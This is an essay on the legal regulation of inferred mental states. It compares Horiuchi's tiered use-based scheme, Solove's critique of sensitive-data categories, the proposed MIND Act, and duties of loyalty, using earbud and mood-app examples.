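Horiuchi, an education researcher at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score comes either from neural signals recorded by a wearable or from the applicant's writing and online posts. The accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both cases, but a law limited to neural data could protect the applicant only in the first.

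Horiuchi's scheme would cover both applicants. It applies when three conditions are met:

- technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label, alert or similar output
- someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, pays attention, remembers, intends or decides
- someone could reasonably link the output to a particular person.

An output doesn't have to be accurate to be covered, and coverage does not make it valid evidence. Horiuchi avoids the term "mental data" because it could encourage institutions to treat a model's guess as a fact about someone's mind. A company also can't avoid coverage by labeling an attention score "engagement" if its documents describe the score as a measure of attention or its customers treat it as one.

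The scheme does not cover ordinary next-word prediction, plain heart-rate readings, or recommendations based only on what someone chose or did. It therefore avoids much of the excess breadth of UNESCO's definition. A shop could freely record a customer's clicks, but the scheme would apply if the shop used them to infer how impatient the customer was.

Some duties begin when a company sets up a system to make such an inference, and more follow when the system produces an output and when someone acts on it. The company must also record how the system produced the output, including the task, the calibration and whether the person cooperated. An employer could then see that a score calibrated in a clinic may not suit job interviews.

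Seven questions determine how strict the duties are:

1. Do the three conditions apply? If not, the scheme does not cover the practice.
2. Does a system infer a mental state and automatically act on it without valid consent, in a way that could override the person's actions, treatment, communication or considered choices? If so, the practice is presumptively prohibited.
3. Is the inference or its use hidden from the person?
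4. Does it feed into a major decision, such as one about a job or insurance? If so, Tier 3 applies.
5. Would refusing put the person at a substantial disadvantage, with no equivalent alternative? If so, Tier 3 applies.
6. Does the practice involve invasive sensors, close integration with the body, continuous monitoring, disclosure of a core attribute to third parties, or a vulnerable person? If so, at least Tier 2 applies.
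7. Could an error in an intervention cause serious harm that is hard to reverse? If so, at least Tier 3 applies.

Everything else is in Tier 1. There is also a second route to prohibition. If Q2 to Q5 stand for a "yes" to those questions, a practice is presumptively prohibited when

Q2 or [(Q3 or Q5) and *C* and (Q4 or *M*)],

where *C* means that the inference concerns a core attribute, such as mental health, religion or political commitment, and *M* means that someone uses it to exploit a personal weakness. Anyone who wants an exception has to prove that it is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

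Horiuchi treats wrong inferences and accurate but intrusive ones as separate problems. A maker therefore can't excuse secret profiling by proving that it is accurate, or a useless score by showing that customers agreed to it.

### The scheme applied to earbuds and a mood app

The table compares the example earbuds with an app that estimates its user's mood from her voice and so falls outside the state definitions of neural data.

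| Practice | Deciding factor | Result | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds score focus only in sessions the wearer starts | No higher category applies | Tier 1 | The maker explains what the score means and how uncertain it is, limits its purposes, allows deletion and does not share data by default |
| App rates mood from a short voice diary | No higher category applies | Tier 1 | The same |
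| Earbuds record whenever she wears them | Continuous monitoring | Tier 2 | The maker also validates the score, including for different groups, gets explicit and renewable permission, and limits retention and secondary uses |
| App analyses her voice all day | Continuous monitoring | Tier 2 | The same |
| An employer uses either score in performance reviews | Major decision | Tier 3 | The employer also reveals the score's role, has it independently reviewed, and gives a human reviewer authority to depart from it |
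| App secretly infers depression and times advertisements to exploit it | Hidden, core attribute, manipulation | Presumptively prohibited | The company must not do it unless an exception applies |

The tiers treat the two products the same way in each matching case. They would also fill a gap that rules for device makers leave. If staff send an employer the weekly scores from their own earbuds, the employer has the main duties, because it chooses what to do with the scores. Where feasible, it must offer an equivalent procedure without any mental-state inference. A works council, regulator or similar body must also be able to examine how the scores affect the whole workforce.

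The scheme would also cover the meditation company that secretly analyses customers' EEG for traits of ADHD. If the company can link the results to customers, it is inferring a core attribute. The scheme would not prohibit this unless the company also made a major decision about the customers or manipulated them. But even Tier 1 requires notice, so the company would have to disclose the analysis.

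The scheme covers AI training less well. Horiuchi excludes raw physiological measurements with no mental meaning attached, and a model's general ability to make inferences alone does not trigger the duties. If Interaxon's Muse headband tells its wearer that her mind is calm, the scheme covers the recording behind that message, and the limit on purposes would make it harder for Interaxon to use the recording for a general brain model. The scheme might not cover an overnight recording used only to report sleep stages, because a sleep stage is arguably a physical state.

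Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional legal design, and nobody has tested whether the duties would reduce harm. Some of the wording is also ambiguous. For instance, the maker of the example earbuds could claim that an hour of recording at a desk is not continuous monitoring, and so stay in Tier 1.

### Solove's case against relying on sensitive data

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. He criticises many state definitions for leaving out the peripheral nervous system, although of the four main state laws only Connecticut's excludes it completely. His larger complaint is that AI can infer so much about mental activity from other data that lawmakers need to rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

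A companion essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026), explains why adding more categories of sensitive data may not work. It gives the example of the retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. A review of 327 studies found that researchers had inferred health, religion, politics and many other attributes from personal data. In one study, Facebook likes predicted political party with 85% accuracy.

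If legislators treat data as sensitive whenever someone could infer something sensitive from them, shopping lists become sensitive and the category loses its purpose. But if they ignore inferences, a company can avoid the rules by inferring what it is not allowed to collect. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a customer who agrees to share her purchases does not know that she is revealing a pregnancy.

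This argument also weakens the broader definitions proposed by UNESCO and by Magee and colleagues, since nobody can list all the data that might reveal a mental state. Horiuchi's trigger is less vulnerable because it depends on what a company infers or sets out to infer. Solove has argued in earlier work that privacy law should regulate according to harm and risk instead of the type of data, which would also focus regulation on use.

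### Use-based rules and basic research

Neuroscientists have their own reasons to prefer use-based rules. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that such rules would protect basic researchers and the people whose data they use "without freezing science". He notes that differing state definitions make it harder for institutions to collect and share brain data. For example, recordings of wrist muscles may count as neural data in Colorado but not in Connecticut.

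A use-based rule could treat the same recording differently depending on how it is used. If a university averages the EEG of 500 volunteers to study how alpha waves change with age, it draws no conclusion about any one of them. An insurer that used one volunteer's recording to estimate her risk of dementia would face much stricter limits.

The current burden on universities may be smaller than this suggests. California's privacy act, for instance, covers for-profit businesses, so it would affect a university laboratory there mainly when the laboratory works with a company.

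Deciding what counts as research is also difficult. Muñoz contributed to an amicus brief supporting Guido Girardi, the Chilean customer who sued Emotiv, and he begins his argument with that case. Yet the Chilean court required separate consent because Emotiv kept recordings for research. If legislators exempted all research, Interaxon could describe training its brain model as research too. An exemption would have to distinguish publishing findings from building a product, and many projects do both.

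### The MIND Act

The proposed federal *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act; U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the FTC study the question before Congress chooses between regulating the signal and regulating the inference. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced it on 29 September 2025. It defines neural data as information obtained by measuring central or peripheral nervous system activity with neurotechnology.

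A separate category, "other related data", covers biometric, physiological or behavioural information that is not a direct measurement of the nervous system but can help infer a cognitive, emotional or psychological state or a neurological condition. The listed types include heart rate variability, eye tracking, voice analysis, facial expressions and sleep patterns. The example earbuds' EEG would be neural data, and the mood app's voice recordings would be other related data. Typing is not listed but could qualify as behavioural information.

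The FTC would have a year to report on how existing laws apply to both categories and what further powers the government needs. It would have to propose a way of classifying the data by possible benefits and harms, along with rules on enforcement and penalties. Its recommendations could include:

- separate, conspicuous consent for using the data to build computational models of the brain
- limits on resale, profiling and targeted advertising
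- uses that would remain prohibited even with a person's consent.

The idea of separate consent for brain models fits the Interaxon case closely. The FTC would also have to examine what happens to recordings when a company goes bankrupt or another company buys it. The bill would authorise $10 million for this work and require annual updates.

The study itself would give customers no new rights, and the bill's only binding limits would apply to federal agencies. After the FTC's report, the White House science office would have 180 days to write guidance on which uses of neurotechnology agencies may adopt. The budget office would then have 60 days to make the guidance binding, and a year later agencies would be banned from violating it. If everyone took the full time allowed, the ban would begin about two years and eight months after the bill became law. It would cover only neurotechnology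 that processes neural data, so it would not stop an agency from estimating its employees' stress from their voices.

The stalled bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. States may get a model law sooner. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, is working on a proposal for how they should regulate neural privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. Nita Farahany, who co-wrote *Beyond neural data*, chairs the commission's study committee on mental privacy.

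### What use-based rules can miss

Inferences are harder to detect than hardware. An inspector can open a pair of earbuds and quickly find EEG sensors, but she would need access to the company's code, documents or staff to learn whether its server also estimates mood, perhaps only for a moment before changing the music. Horiuchi's scheme covers such brief inferences and requires records of them, but the company keeps the records and makes the first decision about which tier applies. Horiuchi accepts that companies may classify their products strategically, and argues that a country without competent reviewers should not authorise the riskier practices.

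Defining an inference is difficult too. Horiuchi's list of mental states includes attention but not fatigue, so a maker could try calling an attention score a fatigue score, the same kind of relabelling that the EU's ban on emotion recognition encourages. Still, regulators already have to decide from advertising and app screens whether a maker is making a medical claim for a wellness product. They could use similar evidence to decide whether a score is presented as a measure of a mental state.

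A more serious problem is that a company may collect the data before anyone knows of the harmful use. Suppose the maker of the example earbuds stores recordings for ten years, and then someone builds a model that detects depression from them. A use-based rule would cover the model, but by then the company might have sold the recordings abroad or lost them to hackers. Horiuchi's preventive duties begin before the first inference, but only once someone configures a system to make one. Solove observes that researchers keep discovering unexpected inferences, which supports limiting collection and storage as well as use.

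Source-based rules can impose those limits from the first day. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* defends "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that brain data need their own rules, as genetic information does. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data* adds that neural data are often more sensitive than other health information and harder to de-identify. Better models may extract more from old recordings, and customers cannot change their brain rhythms the way they can change a stolen password.

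The argument about future models also applies to other data, since a model may one day find signs of illness in an old voice message. But people choose their words and know roughly what they said, whereas nobody can inspect a raw EEG recording and decide which parts to keep private. Pulse and eye movements are also largely involuntary, so EEG differs from other data only in degree.

These replies justify keeping some source-based limits on storing brain recordings and training models on them, but they don't justify leaving decisions based on voice or typing unregulated. The comparison with genetics supports combining the two kinds of rules, because the 2008 US genetic discrimination law limits how health insurers and employers may obtain and use genetic information. Horiuchi also keeps extra duties for invasive sensors and for devices closely integrated with the body, but would not regulate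 a non-invasive EEG earbud more strictly merely because its signal comes from the brain.

### Duties of loyalty

Most of these proposals still rely partly on consent. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) warns that consent may not be enough when technology produces probabilistic inferences that people may not fully understand or control. An alternative is to make the company an information fiduciary, which would have to act in its customers' interests much as a doctor or lawyer must.

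Davis Wright Tremaine describes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's version, under which digital companies would owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. The duty of loyalty would bar them from manipulating users, even if their terms of service allowed it. The maker of the example earbuds could not sell a customer's stress scores to an advertiser that wanted to reach her when she was vulnerable, even if she had ticked a consent box. Another scholar, Katharina Pistor, would go further and treat the people who produce the data as co-owners of the combined dataset.

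Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. For example, a general brain model could be worth a great deal to the earbud maker without visibly harming the customer, so it is unclear whether a duty of loyalty would forbid training the model on her recordings. Even a strict duty of loyalty would bind only the company she bought the earbuds from, not an employer that demanded her focus scores.
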